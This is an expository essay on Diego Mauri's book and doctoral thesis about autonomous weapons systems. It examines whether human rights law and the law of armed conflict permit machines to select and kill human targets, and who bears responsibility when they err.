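# Diego Mauri's Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Protection of the Human Person

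## What is the book, and what question does it ask?

An autonomous weapons system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Several armed forces already own weapons that come close to this description. Since 2014, states have discussed them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that limits particular kinds of arms. Some lawyers want a new treaty on autonomous weapons, while others think the existing law of armed conflict is sufficient.

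In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Protection of the Human Person* (2022), Diego Mauri asks whether the rules that protect people against the use of force allow a machine to decide to kill. The abstract lists four narrower questions: whether states should regulate autonomous weapons or ban them outright, how to ensure compliance with existing rules, whether anyone can properly bear responsibility, and how far the ideas of human dignity and humanity offer legal guidance.

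Mauri, an international lawyer at the University of Palermo, had already addressed these matters in a doctoral thesis, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights Law* (Mauri, 2019). He first examined whether a machine could satisfy each of the detailed rules on force. Then, supposing that it could, perhaps better than a soldier or a police officer, he considered whether the lack of a human decision might still be unlawful. This second question matters in practice because, if existing law already requires a human decision, a treaty ban would only confirm a prohibition that binds states today. The book does not necessarily make the same arguments as the thesis.

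### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A common example is the Israeli Harpy, a munition that searches a designated area for enemy radars. It stores the signal patterns, or "signatures", of certain radars and attacks when its sensors find a match. Mauri explains in the thesis that the operator chooses the class of target but cannot know in advance which radar the weapon will hit.

The Harpy destroys equipment, but South Korea's Super aEgis sentry guns can target people, which is closer to the case that concerns Mauri. The guns guard the demilitarised zone facing North Korea. They use optical, thermal and infrared sensors to find a person and lock on, but an operator has to authorise the shot remotely. Mauri adds that they already seem to have functions that would let them fire without authorisation.

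The difficulty lies in which tasks a machine performs alone, not in autonomy as such. Mauri compares a landmine with a toaster, which both work without human help but raise different concerns. In this debate, the "critical functions" are selecting a target and attacking it. A drone that takes off and lands by itself has plenty of autonomy, but that autonomy raises few legal concerns.

Official definitions of autonomous weapons differ. A 2012 US Department of Defense directive covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if a supervisor can still override it. Christof Heyns, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, used almost the same wording in a 2013 report. A British doctrine note of 2011 reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Mauri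 thinks the British definition implies something like human intelligence, which would make the whole problem one for the future, whereas a fairly simple machine can meet the American definition.

In the thesis, Mauri prefers a scale to a dividing line, and uses a ten-level one from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At Level 5, the machine carries out a suggestion if a human approves it. At Level 6, the human has a limited time to veto it, and at Level 7, the machine acts and then informs the human. Mauri thinks Level 7 is where something new begins, and that it becomes a concern when the action is critical.

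Mauri places ship-based and land-based missile defences around Level 6 because an operator can still stop them, but he doubts that this is always much of a safeguard. The operator may have less than a second to act. People also tend to trust a computer's answer over their own judgement, a habit psychologists call automation bias. These worries underlie the demand for "meaningful human control" (MHC), a requirement that a human keep real control over the critical functions.

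The thesis also describes how a machine might pick out a person. Mauri calls the process "algorithmic target construction", a term from a 2017 briefing by the Geneva Academy, a research centre for humanitarian and human rights law. The system first gathers data about the people in an area, which may include their faces, movements and habits. Algorithms then compare those people with profiles statistically linked to certain kinds of conduct, and someone who fits a profile becomes a target.

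The model is the "signature strike", a type of American drone attack that targets people for their pattern of behaviour, without the attackers knowing who they are. A human still decides whether to fire in these strikes, but an autonomous weapon would make that decision by calculation too.

A machine "decides" only in a loose sense. Its output follows from its program and data, which Mauri contrasts with the spontaneity of human choice. He calls machine autonomy "a sophisticated camouflage for heteronomy", meaning rule by someone else, because people always determine how much a machine may do without them. The legal duty therefore falls on those people, who must not delegate life-and-death decisions to a machine if the law reserves such decisions for humans.

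### Two bodies of law and their tests

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how parties to an armed conflict use force, whether the conflict is between states or involves armed groups within a state. Its main written sources are the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols. International human rights law (IHRL) protects individuals against states and governs the use of force in policing. It applies at all times, alongside IHL during armed conflict and alone otherwise. Scholars have several theories about how the two bodies of law interact during a conflict.

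Suppose a state installs an armed robot on its border. In peacetime, international human rights law (IHRL) alone determines whether the robot may fire at someone who crosses. If war breaks out and enemy soldiers cross, international humanitarian law (IHL) also applies. IHL is more permissive because it generally allows an attack on a soldier who poses no immediate threat.

Under IHL, the principle of distinction requires attackers to target only military objectives, combatants and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. They must spare other civilians and any fighter who has surrendered or is too badly hurt to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care to spare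 civilians. This includes doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing means that reduce civilian harm, and cancelling or suspending the attack if it no longer meets the requirements of distinction and proportionality.

The starting point in IHRL is the right to life. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits arbitrary deprivation of life. The European Convention on Human Rights is more specific. Apart from its provision on the death penalty, it permits killing only when the force used was "no more than absolutely necessary" to defend a person from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape, or to lawfully quell a riot or insurrection.

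Three tests follow from this right. Legality means domestic law must authorise the use of force and regulate it adequately. Necessity means officials may use force only when nothing less harmful would achieve a legitimate aim, and only as much as that aim requires. Proportionality means the harm must be reasonable in relation to the danger, so officials may generally use lethal force only against a threat of death or serious injury.

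"Proportionality" therefore has two easily confused meanings. Under IHL, the assessment counts harm to civilians but not the lives of enemy combatants. Under IHRL, it starts with the person the weapon is aimed at. A machine that could estimate civilian casualties well might still be unable to judge whether a suspect with a knife is dangerous enough to shoot.

### The structure of the book

Edward Elgar published the 290-page book in May 2022 in its *Elgar International Law and Technology* series, edited by Nicholas Tsagourias and Russell Buchan of the University of Sheffield. The University of Palermo lists it as Mauri's first monograph.

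The book begins with a foreword and an introductory chapter that shares its main title. Chapter 2 is "Sketching the debate". Chapter 3 covers autonomous weapons under international human rights law, and Chapter 4 covers them under international humanitarian law. Chapter 5 is about the "accountability gap", where an autonomous weapon causes unlawful harm and nobody can be held responsible. Chapter 6 is titled "Building the bridge to the future", which fits the "normative solutions" promised in the abstract for how humans and machines should interact in this field.

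The thesis has four chapters in a different order. It begins with technology, which Mauri presents as the latest stage in a long history of growing distance between fighters and their enemies. The crossbow, an early case, allowed a peasant with little training to bring down a knight, and in 1139 the Second Lateran Council prohibited its use against Christians. Gunpowder, aircraft and armed drones increased the distance further. Mauri argues that with autonomous weapons, humans may be absent from the individual decision as well as from the battlefield.

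Chapter II of the thesis covers IHL, and Chapter III covers IHRL. Chapter IV, the last, critically appraises meaningful human control. It includes a long section on responsibility, in which Mauri considers individuals, companies and states in turn as part of an inquiry into the purpose of human control.

Unlike the thesis, the book covers human rights law, which applies at all times, before IHL, which applies only in armed conflict. Accountability now has its own chapter, and meaningful human control no longer appears in a chapter title. The book's title does not include the word "lethal", whereas in the thesis Mauri confined the analysis to weapons whose decisions result in death.

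Mauri also leaves out the law on when a state may use force against another state, because he thinks it would draw attention away from the individual the machine attacks. He excludes autonomous cyber weapons because his interest is in physical force against people.

### The author and his sources

Mauri wrote the thesis at Palermo under Pasquale De Sena, who had lectured on human dignity and international law at The Hague Academy of International Law in 2016. In the introduction, Mauri recalls De Sena asking the doctoral students why everyone now uses the word "dignity" so often. Mauri suggests that people use it when dignity is under threat.

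Mauri's curriculum vitae (2024) lists a research stay at the University of Notre Dame from January to March 2018 with Mary Ellen O'Connell, an international lawyer whose work on lethal force and the right to life he cites in the thesis. It also lists him as a delegate of the Holy See at the Geneva meetings on autonomous weapons in April 2016, November 2017 and August 2018. He therefore knows the talks first-hand, but as a representative of one of the participants. He later published an article on the Holy See's position.

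The book's bibliography takes up 24 pages, but the thesis shows more fully how Mauri uses his sources. He takes the rules from treaties and reads them together with official commentaries and the customary law study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the organisation that promotes IHL.

None of the court decisions in the thesis's discussion of human rights concerns an autonomous weapon, so Mauri often uses case law for analogies. In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), for instance, the European Court of Human Rights applied a test of "strict necessity" to secret surveillance because of the power of the new technology. Mauri infers that the conditions should be even stricter when a machine collects personal data to find someone to shoot. The inference is reasonable, although the Court was ruling on privacy rather than killing.

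The book also draws on the policy debate, including Heyns's 2013 report to the UN and the talk that Marco Sassòli, a scholar of IHL, gave at an ICRC expert meeting in Geneva in 2014. Military documents show why armed forces want these weapons. In 2016 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, cited fewer casualties, better data handling and faster decisions. The Board ended its opening scenario by imagining America's adversaries with the same technology.

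The introduction to the thesis relies heavily on philosophy. Mauri takes from the German jurist Carl Schmitt the claim that when weapons are very unequal, the stronger fighter comes to see an enemy with no chance of winning as a mere object of violence. The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou had applied a similar idea to drones, which he said divide the world into a safe zone for the operator and a hostile zone where the enemy is merely dangerous material. Mauri extends the idea to autonomous weapons, where there is a human being on only one side of the encounter.

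None of this establishes a legal rule, and Mauri anticipates the objection that his reasoning is too moral for a lawyer. He replies that international law itself contains principles open to moral considerations, namely human dignity in international human rights law and the principle of humanity in international humanitarian law. He explores the principle of humanity through the Martens Clause, an 1899 treaty provision that keeps people under the protection of "the laws of humanity" where no specific rule applies.

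## Can autonomous weapons obey the existing rules, and who answers when they do not?

Before turning to those principles, Mauri asks in the thesis whether any of the detailed rules on the use of force requires a human to make the decision. If a rule requires only a correct decision, the complaint that machines make bad ones is about engineering. Mauri calls this complaint the "technological objection" and expects it to weaken as machines improve.

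A hypothetical system illustrates the test. Its sensors detect men carrying rifles, and it fires at anyone who fits that profile. The police use it to raid a house, and later an army uses it in battle. The system is a crude case of algorithmic target construction, because data about how a man looks and what he carries replace a judgement about the man himself.

### The police raid

Legality is the easiest test for autonomous weapons to pass. The UN's 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms call for rules on when officers may use particular weapons. Mauri sees no conflict between this requirement and autonomy, since a state can write such rules for machines too.

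The hypothetical system fails the test of necessity. Police must try persuasion and negotiation before force, and less harmful weapons before lethal ones. The man with the rifle may be a licensed owner who heard a noise, or he may be about to put the gun down, and the profile does not distinguish either case from that of a gunman about to fire. The legal scholar Thompson Chengeta argues more generally that machines cannot read a suspect's intentions. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, writing about war, adds that recognising surrender is hard for a computer because it must perceive a gesture and understand from the context whether it is genuine.

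Mauri replies by imagining a better machine facing a gunman who is barricaded in a building and shooting at bystanders. The machine would have to approach him, order him to surrender and use force only if he refused. Unlike a police officer, it has no life to lose, so it could wait to fire until he had shot at it, or carry only less-lethal weapons, although these can also kill.

The scenario resembles what happened in Dallas in 2016, when police used a remote-controlled robot to deliver an explosive that killed a cornered gunman. O'Connell argued that the police had no immediate need to kill him. Humans decided to kill him, but the case suggests that sending a robot does not by itself make police more patient.

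On proportionality, the European Court of Human Rights held in *Nachova v. Bulgaria* (2005) that police may not shoot a fugitive who threatens nobody, even if he will otherwise escape. A man running from the raid with a rifle on his back would still match the weapon's target profile, though a more capable system might take his behaviour into account.

Mistakes are harder to deal with. The Court excuses an officer who kills because of a mistaken belief, if the officer held it honestly and for good reasons. It set this standard in *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), after British soldiers in Gibraltar shot three suspected IRA members who they wrongly thought were about to detonate a bomb.

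A machine has no beliefs, so Mauri proposes reviewing its use of force afterwards. An investigator would open the system's records, assess its performance and compare it with what a human officer would have done. If the two matched, the use of force would be proportionate.

Mauri's substitute changes the standard more than he allows. In *Armani da Silva v. United Kingdom* (2016), about a Brazilian man whom London police mistook for a suicide bomber, the Court judged the officers' belief from their own position. Mauri would judge the machine from the outside, which works only if people can use the records to explain what it did.

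In *McCann*, the Court accepted the soldiers' mistake but still found a violation of the right to life, because the authorities had planned and controlled the operation carelessly. Mauri therefore examines three wider duties of the state that apply before and after a shot is fired.

One duty is to choose weapons carefully. In *Isayeva v. Russia* (2005), the Court condemned Russia for dropping heavy bombs on a Chechen village. But in *Finogenov v. Russia*, it did not find the use of an incapacitating gas in a Moscow theatre siege disproportionate, because the gas left the hostages a high chance of survival. Mauri infers that a machine able to stop a bomber without harming bystanders would satisfy this duty.

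States must also train their agents, and according to *Nachova*, that training should teach officers to respect human life as a fundamental value. Mauri accepts that no algorithm can understand that value. He compares such systems with spam filters, which sort email well without understanding it. Supporters of autonomous weapons can answer that the purpose of training is restraint, so a machine doesn't need to understand the value if its program never lets it use more force than a well-trained officer would.

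That answer is right about the result, but it assumes the programmers have foreseen the situations in which restraint matters. Officers need to understand the value of life partly because their instructions will not cover everything.

Finally, the state must investigate deaths and identify those responsible. Autonomous weapons might improve investigations, because a "black box" could record more than a frightened officer remembers. But the state breaches this duty if nobody can reconstruct why the machine fired or assign responsibility for an unlawful killing. Subject to those two conditions, Mauri concludes that the case law on the right to life does not require a human to be present at the decision to use force.

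### The same system in battle

The profile is much more useful on the battlefield, because an army may generally attack enemy soldiers who pose no immediate threat. The system can still wrongly target armed civilians, such as a farmer guarding his animals, and fighters who are wounded or trying to surrender.

Some rules of IHL apply to the weapon itself. The ban on unnecessary suffering covers weapons, such as poison and expanding bullets, that are designed to cause harm out of proportion to any military purpose or to make death inevitable. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, American specialists in the law of war, argue that autonomy "has no direct bearing" on this ban. If an autonomous system fired expanding bullets, the bullets would be unlawful. Mauri largely agrees, though he thinks the ban would cover a machine that could not assess its target on the spot.

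The ban on indiscriminate weapons covers those that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military target or whose effects the attacker cannot limit. Germany's V-1 and V-2 weapons, used against Britain in the Second World War, were too inaccurate to aim at a particular military objective. In *Martić* (2007), the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reached a similar conclusion about an unguided rocket carrying 288 bomblets, which Serb forces had fired at its maximum range. An autonomous weapon with good sensors could be far more precise than these weapons, so Mauri finds that the rule does not prohibit autonomous weapons as a category.

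States must also review new weapons before they use them. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a weapon in some or all circumstances. Each state runs its own review without international supervision and must repeat it after modifying the weapon. It is harder to say when a system that keeps learning after approval needs another review, because its behaviour may change without anyone deciding to modify it.

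Chengeta thinks that a sufficiently autonomous machine is a "robo-combatant" rather than a weapon, so the weapons review required by Article 36 would not apply to it. Mauri finds the comparisons with weapons and with combatants unsatisfactory, but he applies the rules for both. A machine that passes the review must therefore still satisfy the rules on choosing targets.

Algorithmic target construction matters most for distinction. Some objects are easy to classify, and a sensor can be trained to distinguish a tank from a car. Others become military objectives through their use or intended purpose. In a dispute between Eritrea and Ethiopia, an arbitral commission accepted a power station as a lawful target before it had started to produce electricity, because the Eritrean army was going to benefit from it, which a camera could not have detected.

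People are at least as hard to classify as objects. Insurgents rarely wear uniforms, and a profile based on being armed would count an armed farmer as a fighter and miss an unarmed scout directing enemy fire. Yet Mauri observes that the rule of distinction, in form, sorts people and objects into categories. If that is all the rule demands, target construction could become adequate, and a machine with many sensors and no emotions might sort more accurately than a tired soldier.

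Proportionality is harder to reduce to categories. Suppose the system correctly identifies six enemy fighters beside a crowded clinic. It must weigh the military advantage of killing them against the expected harm to patients, and the law gives no formula for doing so. In the *Galić* case (2003), the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

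Sassòli would let a machine make this assessment only if it received constant updates about military operations and plans. Schmitt and Thurnher also doubt that machines will soon be able to judge military advantage on their own. They add that the legal standard for both humans and machines is reasonableness, not perfection.

Mauri goes further than these cautious supporters. Humans have always made such contextual judgements, and hardly anyone calls them unlawful for being subjective. He expects that algorithms will eventually reproduce these judgements, and that the difficulty of making them will then no longer count as a legal objection.

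Lawyers disagree about who will have to take precautions. Kenneth Anderson, Daniel Reisner and Matthew Waxman, who argue that existing law can govern these weapons, think commanders will take most precautions while planning the operation. Mauri points out that most of the drafters of the rule on precautions also wanted it to cover junior officers making rapid decisions in close combat. If machines fight there, they may have to cancel attacks themselves. An emergency stop would help, but a human may be too slow to use it.

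William Boothby, a British specialist in weapons law, compares a hypothetical autonomous weapon with a cruise missile, which nobody can recall after launch. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a missile's operator has usually chosen a particular target before launch, while the autonomous weapon may select its victim hours after anyone last checked the area.

### How far the reply to the sceptics goes

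Schmitt, Sassòli and the American roboticist Ronald Arkin all think that compliance depends on performance, though they do not all want the same thing. Arkin asks only that machines perform at least as well as human fighters. A machine feels neither fear nor anger and can process more data than a soldier. Sassòli also rejects the comparison between targeting and capital punishment, because an attacker classifies someone as a lawful target without judging that person's guilt.

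Mauri grants most of this to show that a ban cannot rest on technical failure alone. Opponents whose only objection is that machines confuse farmers with fighters will have no objection left once machines stop doing so. This is a strong argument against basing a permanent ban on current defects.

It is much weaker as a defence of any actual weapon, because "sooner or later" gives no date and a state must obey the law on the day it attacks. Several specialists would therefore confine these weapons to simple environments with few civilians. The same armed-man system might be lawful against an isolated military position but unlawful in a town.

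### Why individuals and companies may escape liability

Heyns feared an accountability gap. He wrote in his 2013 report that if "the nature of a weapon renders responsibility for its consequences impossible", its use should count as unethical and unlawful. Almost nobody wants to put the machine itself on trial, because it has no moral agency.

There is no responsibility gap when a commander deliberately sends the armed-man system into a crowded market to kill civilians, or knows that it will kill them and does not care. The commander can be criminally responsible, and so can a programmer who designed the system for such an attack. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, calls these the easy cases.

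Criminal responsibility is hardest to assign when nobody intended or foresaw the killing. Many teams may have written the software, so prosecutors may struggle to identify one person whose error caused the death. International criminal law also rarely punishes negligence. Mauri notes that domestic criminal law often does, which narrows the gap in responsibility. But if the weapon behaved in a way no reasonable person could have predicted, nobody was negligent either, and punishing someone anyway would abandon the principle that criminal guilt requires personal fault.

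Some lawyers look to command responsibility, which makes a superior liable for crimes that he knew or had reason to know about and failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly because a machine cannot commit a crime as a human subordinate can, and a commander whose system has always worked well may have had no warning. Peter Margulies, another American law professor, would adapt the doctrine by requiring commanders to review the system regularly and to be able to override it. In the thesis, Mauri treats this as evidence that accountability might not require a human to approve each attack.

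In *Accountability in Autonomous Combat*, Igor Vuletić (2025) proposes a new crime of negligently deploying autonomous weapon systems. This would help where a commander skipped tests or ignored a warning, but it would not cover accidents that careful people could not have foreseen.

Companies are another possible defendant. A manufacturer may be liable in domestic law for a defective product, and civil claims avoid some of the difficulties of proving individual guilt. Victims still face serious obstacles:

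- A company may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets.
- The death will often have happened abroad, so a court may refuse to hear the case.
- Some countries, including the United States, give military contractors broad immunity from civil claims.

Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, would make claims easier. Critics reply that manufacturers would add the cost to the price of the weapons, so the state buying them would pay.

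### Making the state pay

A state is responsible for its internationally wrongful acts, including those that involve AI, a basic principle restated in the humanitarian journal Alternatives Humanitaires (2026). In the thesis, Mauri calls state responsibility the least explored route to accountability and possibly the most promising. He develops the idea in *'Killer Pays'* (2024), a chapter on armed conflict that first appeared in Italian as *Chi uccide paga* (2023).

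The chapter separates three kinds of wrongful targeting. Existing law makes a state responsible if it deliberately uses an autonomous weapon against civilians, just as it would for a missile. The state is also responsible under existing law if it tested the weapon badly, used it in unsuitable surroundings or missed a malfunction it should have noticed. The difficult case is what Mauri calls a "false positive", where the weapon attacks the wrong person although the state took every reasonable precaution.

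The general law of state responsibility does not require fault. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on the subject, whether fault is needed depends on the particular rule that the state may have broken. The rules on precautions contain a standard of care, because they require what is "feasible" or "reasonable". Mauri concludes that an honest and reasonable mistake does not breach any obligation.

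Past cases support Mauri. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission treated some bombing errors as tragic consequences of war, not as wrongful acts. After an American drone killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon called the strike an "honest mistake". The United States often makes *ex gratia* payments after such deaths, without accepting a legal duty to pay.

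Whether victims have a legal claim depends on whether the weapon malfunctioned or produced a false positive, and the state that fired it usually holds the evidence. Mauri insists that operators must be able to "interrogate" the system and get an explanation they can understand. Without one, a state could describe almost any failure as unforeseeable.

A state might also plead force majeure, which excuses a breach when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes compliance materially impossible. Under the 2001 articles, a state cannot use this excuse if it helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk of it, so a state that knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon may struggle to rely on it. Force majeure and the duty to make reparation, which can include compensation or a formal apology, arise only when there has been a breach, so neither applies to a genuine false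 positive.

Mauri considers two ways to close this gap. One is for courts to interpret existing duties more strictly, as the European Court of Human Rights did in *Kotilainen v. Finland* (2020), after a gunman killed ten people at a school. He held his weapon lawfully and the authorities did not know of an immediate threat, but the Court found that Finland had breached a special duty of diligence because the police should have confiscated the gun. Mauri doubts that stricter interpretation is enough, because many military powers are outside the jurisdiction of such courts and stretching the law so far could damage it.

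Mauri prefers a new treaty modelled on space law. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object is "absolutely liable" for damage on the Earth's surface, even if the launch was lawful and nobody was careless. The reasoning is that the launching state alone created the danger. If the object damages another spacecraft, the state is liable only if it was at fault, because both sides took the risk.

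The treaty Mauri proposes would keep responsibility for fault and add strict liability for false positives. It would also set testing standards and let victims bring claims, perhaps before a special commission. The name "killer pays" adapts the "polluter pays" principle of environmental law.

The 1972 convention is not a very encouraging precedent. In its best-known case, involving the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada half of what Canada had claimed and did not expressly accept liability. The analogy is also imperfect because a satellite falls on people by accident, while a weapon is built to attack them. Mauri admits that the states most likely to use autonomous weapons may never join.

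Crootof first used the term "war torts" in an article on autonomous weapons, but her proposal in *War Torts* (2022) is broader. She argues that states should compensate civilians for harm in war, whatever the weapon and whether or not the attack was lawful. *'Killer Pays'* quotes her view that the gap is "built into the structure of the law of armed conflict". If so, a treaty covering only autonomous weapons would, oddly, let a family claim compensation for a reasonable mistake by a machine but not by a pilot.

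Magdalena Pacholska's *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) also approaches the problem through state responsibility, and refers to the gap that autonomous weapons would "ostensibly" produce. It applies the law of wrongful acts, whereas Crootof and Mauri would make states pay even when they had committed no wrongful act.

Mauri thinks the possibility of such a remedy refutes the argument that autonomous weapons are unlawful because nobody can be held responsible for what they do. He is right that the gap is not inevitable, but the treaty he proposes does not exist. Compensation would also meet only part of the need, because the farmer's family might still never learn why the weapon targeted him or see anyone held to account for sending it.

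## If the machine broke no rule, would the law still object?

Suppose an enemy soldier is walking alone on a road, far from any civilians. He is unhurt and has not surrendered. An autonomous weapon correctly identifies him and kills him. The attack complies with every rule on targeting, so nobody has committed a wrong to answer for. In *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020), Mauri considers a case like this because neither technical failure nor the accountability gap can explain why it might be unlawful.

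Mauri thinks a killing by an autonomous weapon needs a legal justification even if the weapon broke no rule. The detailed rules govern how an attacker uses force, but not who or what may decide to use it, because a human always made that decision. Mauri calls the errors of autonomous weapons their "pathology" and the absence of a human decision their "physiology". Even a weapon that never malfunctions lacks that decision, so he wants lawyers to settle whether its absence is permissible before they ask how well the machine performs.

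He takes this approach from the Holy See, the Catholic Church's central government, which takes part in diplomacy much as a state does. Its representative told the 2014 Geneva meeting that decisions over life and death call for compassion and insight, qualities that are "neither replaceable nor programmable". A sniper watching the soldier might pity him and lower the rifle, but the weapon will fire at anyone who meets its conditions for attack.

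Mauri concedes, however, that no rule obliges the sniper, or anyone else, to spare a lawful target, and that the argument from compassion therefore has "at best a moral relevance". If the targeted soldier has no legal right to mercy, he loses no legal right when a machine incapable of mercy replaces the sniper. Mauri therefore needs a principle that protects something other than the chance of being spared, and he looks for one in both human rights law and the law of armed conflict.

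### Human dignity

Mauri begins with the ban on arbitrary killing in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The drafters disagreed about whether "arbitrary" meant only "against the law" or also "unjust". The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, has since interpreted the word broadly to include injustice, unpredictability and unreasonableness.

Mauri regards the argument that a killing is arbitrary merely because no human decided on it as a proposal for future law at most. He thinks reasonableness requires only that people be able to explain why the machine fired, a requirement he also derives from the duty to investigate. If they can, the lack of a human decision does not make the killing arbitrary.

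Data protection law looks more promising. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and a Council of Europe convention both give people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. It seems strange to bar an algorithm from refusing someone credit on its own but allow it to decide on its own to kill him.

Mauri finds this reasoning appealing but warns against it, because checking someone's credit and confronting a gunman are very different situations. The right also has exceptions. A state may allow automated decisions by law if it provides adequate safeguards, and the EU regulation does not cover police work against crime. Mauri therefore uses these instruments only to support the demand for an explanation.

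That leaves human dignity itself. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights proclaims that all human beings are born "free and equal in dignity and rights", and many later treaties use the word without defining it. Courts and UN bodies usually attach it to another right. In *Tyrer v. United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights condemned the birching of a boy partly because it treated him "as an object in the power of authorities". A UN committee used dignity to broaden the right to housing beyond having a roof over one's head.

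Mauri doubts that international human rights law contains a separate right to dignity, although the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights offers some basis for one. He also points out that arguments from dignity can be circular. In *Bouyid v. Belgium* (2015), a case about police officers who slapped two young men, the European Court of Human Rights held that force diminishes human dignity when the person's own conduct has not made it strictly necessary. The finding about dignity depends entirely on the finding about necessity. On this reasoning, a killing by a machine would violate dignity only if it was unnecessary, and an unnecessary killing is already unlawful.

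Christof Heyns, the former UN Special Rapporteur, tried to give dignity its own content. He wrote that a person targeted by a computer is reduced to "the zeros and the ones of bits". He also argued that a machine takes away the target's hope that the attacker will relent. He compared this with the death penalty and life imprisonment without parole, which give up on a person. Mauri thinks the comparison only partly works, because police and soldiers, unlike a sentencing court, may have a split second to decide.

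Ozlem Ulgen, a legal scholar, relies on Immanuel Kant's idea that every person is an end in himself. On this view, an autonomous weapon treats its target as something to dispose of efficiently. To make this a legal argument, Ulgen appeals to "elementary considerations of humanity", a phrase the International Court of Justice has used since 1949. Mauri replies that the same problem remains, since it is equally unclear whether those considerations are a source of law.

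Philosophers have doubts about the moral argument too. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Alex Leveringhaus (2022) notes that people appeal to dignity both for and against physician-assisted suicide, which suggests that the concept rarely settles hard cases. He also works within a tradition of just war theory in which combatants have no moral claim against being killed by the enemy. States use soldiers as instruments in any war. Anyone who thinks the weapon violated the dignity of the soldier on the road must therefore explain what it did to him that the sniper would not have done.

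Civilians do have a claim not to be deliberately killed, but Leveringhaus argues that this does not set autonomous weapons apart from other weapons either. A commander who programs one to kill civilians violates their dignity, but so does a commander who bombs them to frighten the enemy into surrender. Leveringhaus criticizes autonomous weapons on other grounds. He argues that they prevent humans from revising a decision to kill, and he considers their unpredictability a serious problem.

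Older weapons make the dignity argument even harder to defend. An artillery crew shelling a trench usually knows nothing about the individuals in it, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. Mauri does not directly address this in his discussion of dignity. A defender could answer that the artillery crew at least decides to attack that trench at that moment. This answer is harder to apply to landmines, because nobody decides on the particular attack. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, but they did so by treaty and mainly because of the harm to civilians.

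Governments have not made the concept of dignity much clearer. Germany said in Geneva in 2014 that even in war "human beings cannot be made simple objects of machine action". A year later, Denmark described dignity as one of the debate's "almost poetical expressions". Mauri concludes that people who say autonomous weapons violate human dignity are saying what they wish the law were, rather than what it is. He would like dignity to support a ban, but thinks those who invoke it must first work out what it requires.

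### The Martens Clause

Mauri has more hope for the principle of humanity in IHL, because lawyers have debated its legal force for longer. The main text is the Martens Clause, which applies to cases the treaties don't cover and invokes established custom, "the laws of humanity" and the public conscience.

The clause began as a diplomatic compromise. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, delegates argued about civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. The military powers wanted to be able to execute them, while smaller states, which feared occupation, wanted them treated as lawful combatants. The Russian delegate, Fyodor Martens, proposed a deliberately vague formula that both sides could accept. States later repeated it almost word for word in the Geneva Conventions, their Additional Protocols and the preamble to the CCW.

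Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can prohibit anything by itself. On the restrictive view, it only helps interpret other rules. Many states took this view in the *Nuclear Weapons* case, on which the International Court of Justice gave its opinion in 1996. The clause alone has never outlawed a weapon, but courts have cited it to confirm a result they could reach anyway, to support a new interpretation, or to reject the inference that an army may do whatever a treaty does not mention.

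Mauri objects that this makes the clause almost pointless. He argues that the clause already mentions custom, so its references to humanity and public conscience must add something. His textual argument is reasonable, but diplomats wrote the clause to end a quarrel, so some of its words may well have no separate legal effect.

Several lawyers give the clause more force:

- **Antonio Cassese**, an Italian international lawyer, thought it changes how custom forms. Custom normally requires both consistent state practice and *opinio juris*, the belief that the law demands that practice. Under the clause, a strong belief can make up for weak practice. The Yugoslavia tribunal took the same approach in *Kupreškić* (2000).
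- **Mary Ellen O'Connell** places the clause in the natural law tradition, which holds that some norms bind states without their consent.
- **Theodor Meron**, an international judge and scholar, wrote that humanity and conscience cannot outlaw a weapon on their own "except in extreme cases". Mauri replies that a source of law cannot be binding on some occasions and not on others.

Mauri adopts the reading of the Italian lawyer Paolo Benvenuti, who described the principles of humanity as the "universal, and at the same time historically determined" foundation of IHL. The principles are always present, but lawyers rarely need them because a treaty or custom usually covers the case. They apply directly where no specific rule exists.

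Their content also develops. In the eighteenth century, humanity meant limiting suffering, and in the twentieth it came to include human rights and dignity. Mauri argues that it now requires a human to deliberate on every use of lethal force against a person. The philosopher Peter Asaro had described this requirement as "assumed but never stated", and Mauri thinks people have noticed it only because technology threatens it.

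Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher accept that the clause may fill gaps but see none here, since the rules on targeting already cover the attack on the soldier. Mauri sees a gap because those rules do not specify who must decide. They disagree about whether the choice of decision-maker is a separate legal question. History does not help Mauri much, because until recently no machine could choose a human target, and soldiers would have made the choice whether or not the law required it.

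Because the argument depends on the target being human, Mauri accepts that it does not apply in the same way to a weapon that attacks only missiles or radars.

In the article, Mauri raises two objections to his own reading: most states and lawyers give the clause a smaller role, and a principle whose content changes with history invites arbitrary conclusions. He answers that a "principled discussion" of the values involved could overcome both. His answer describes how states might come to agree with him but does not show that they already do.

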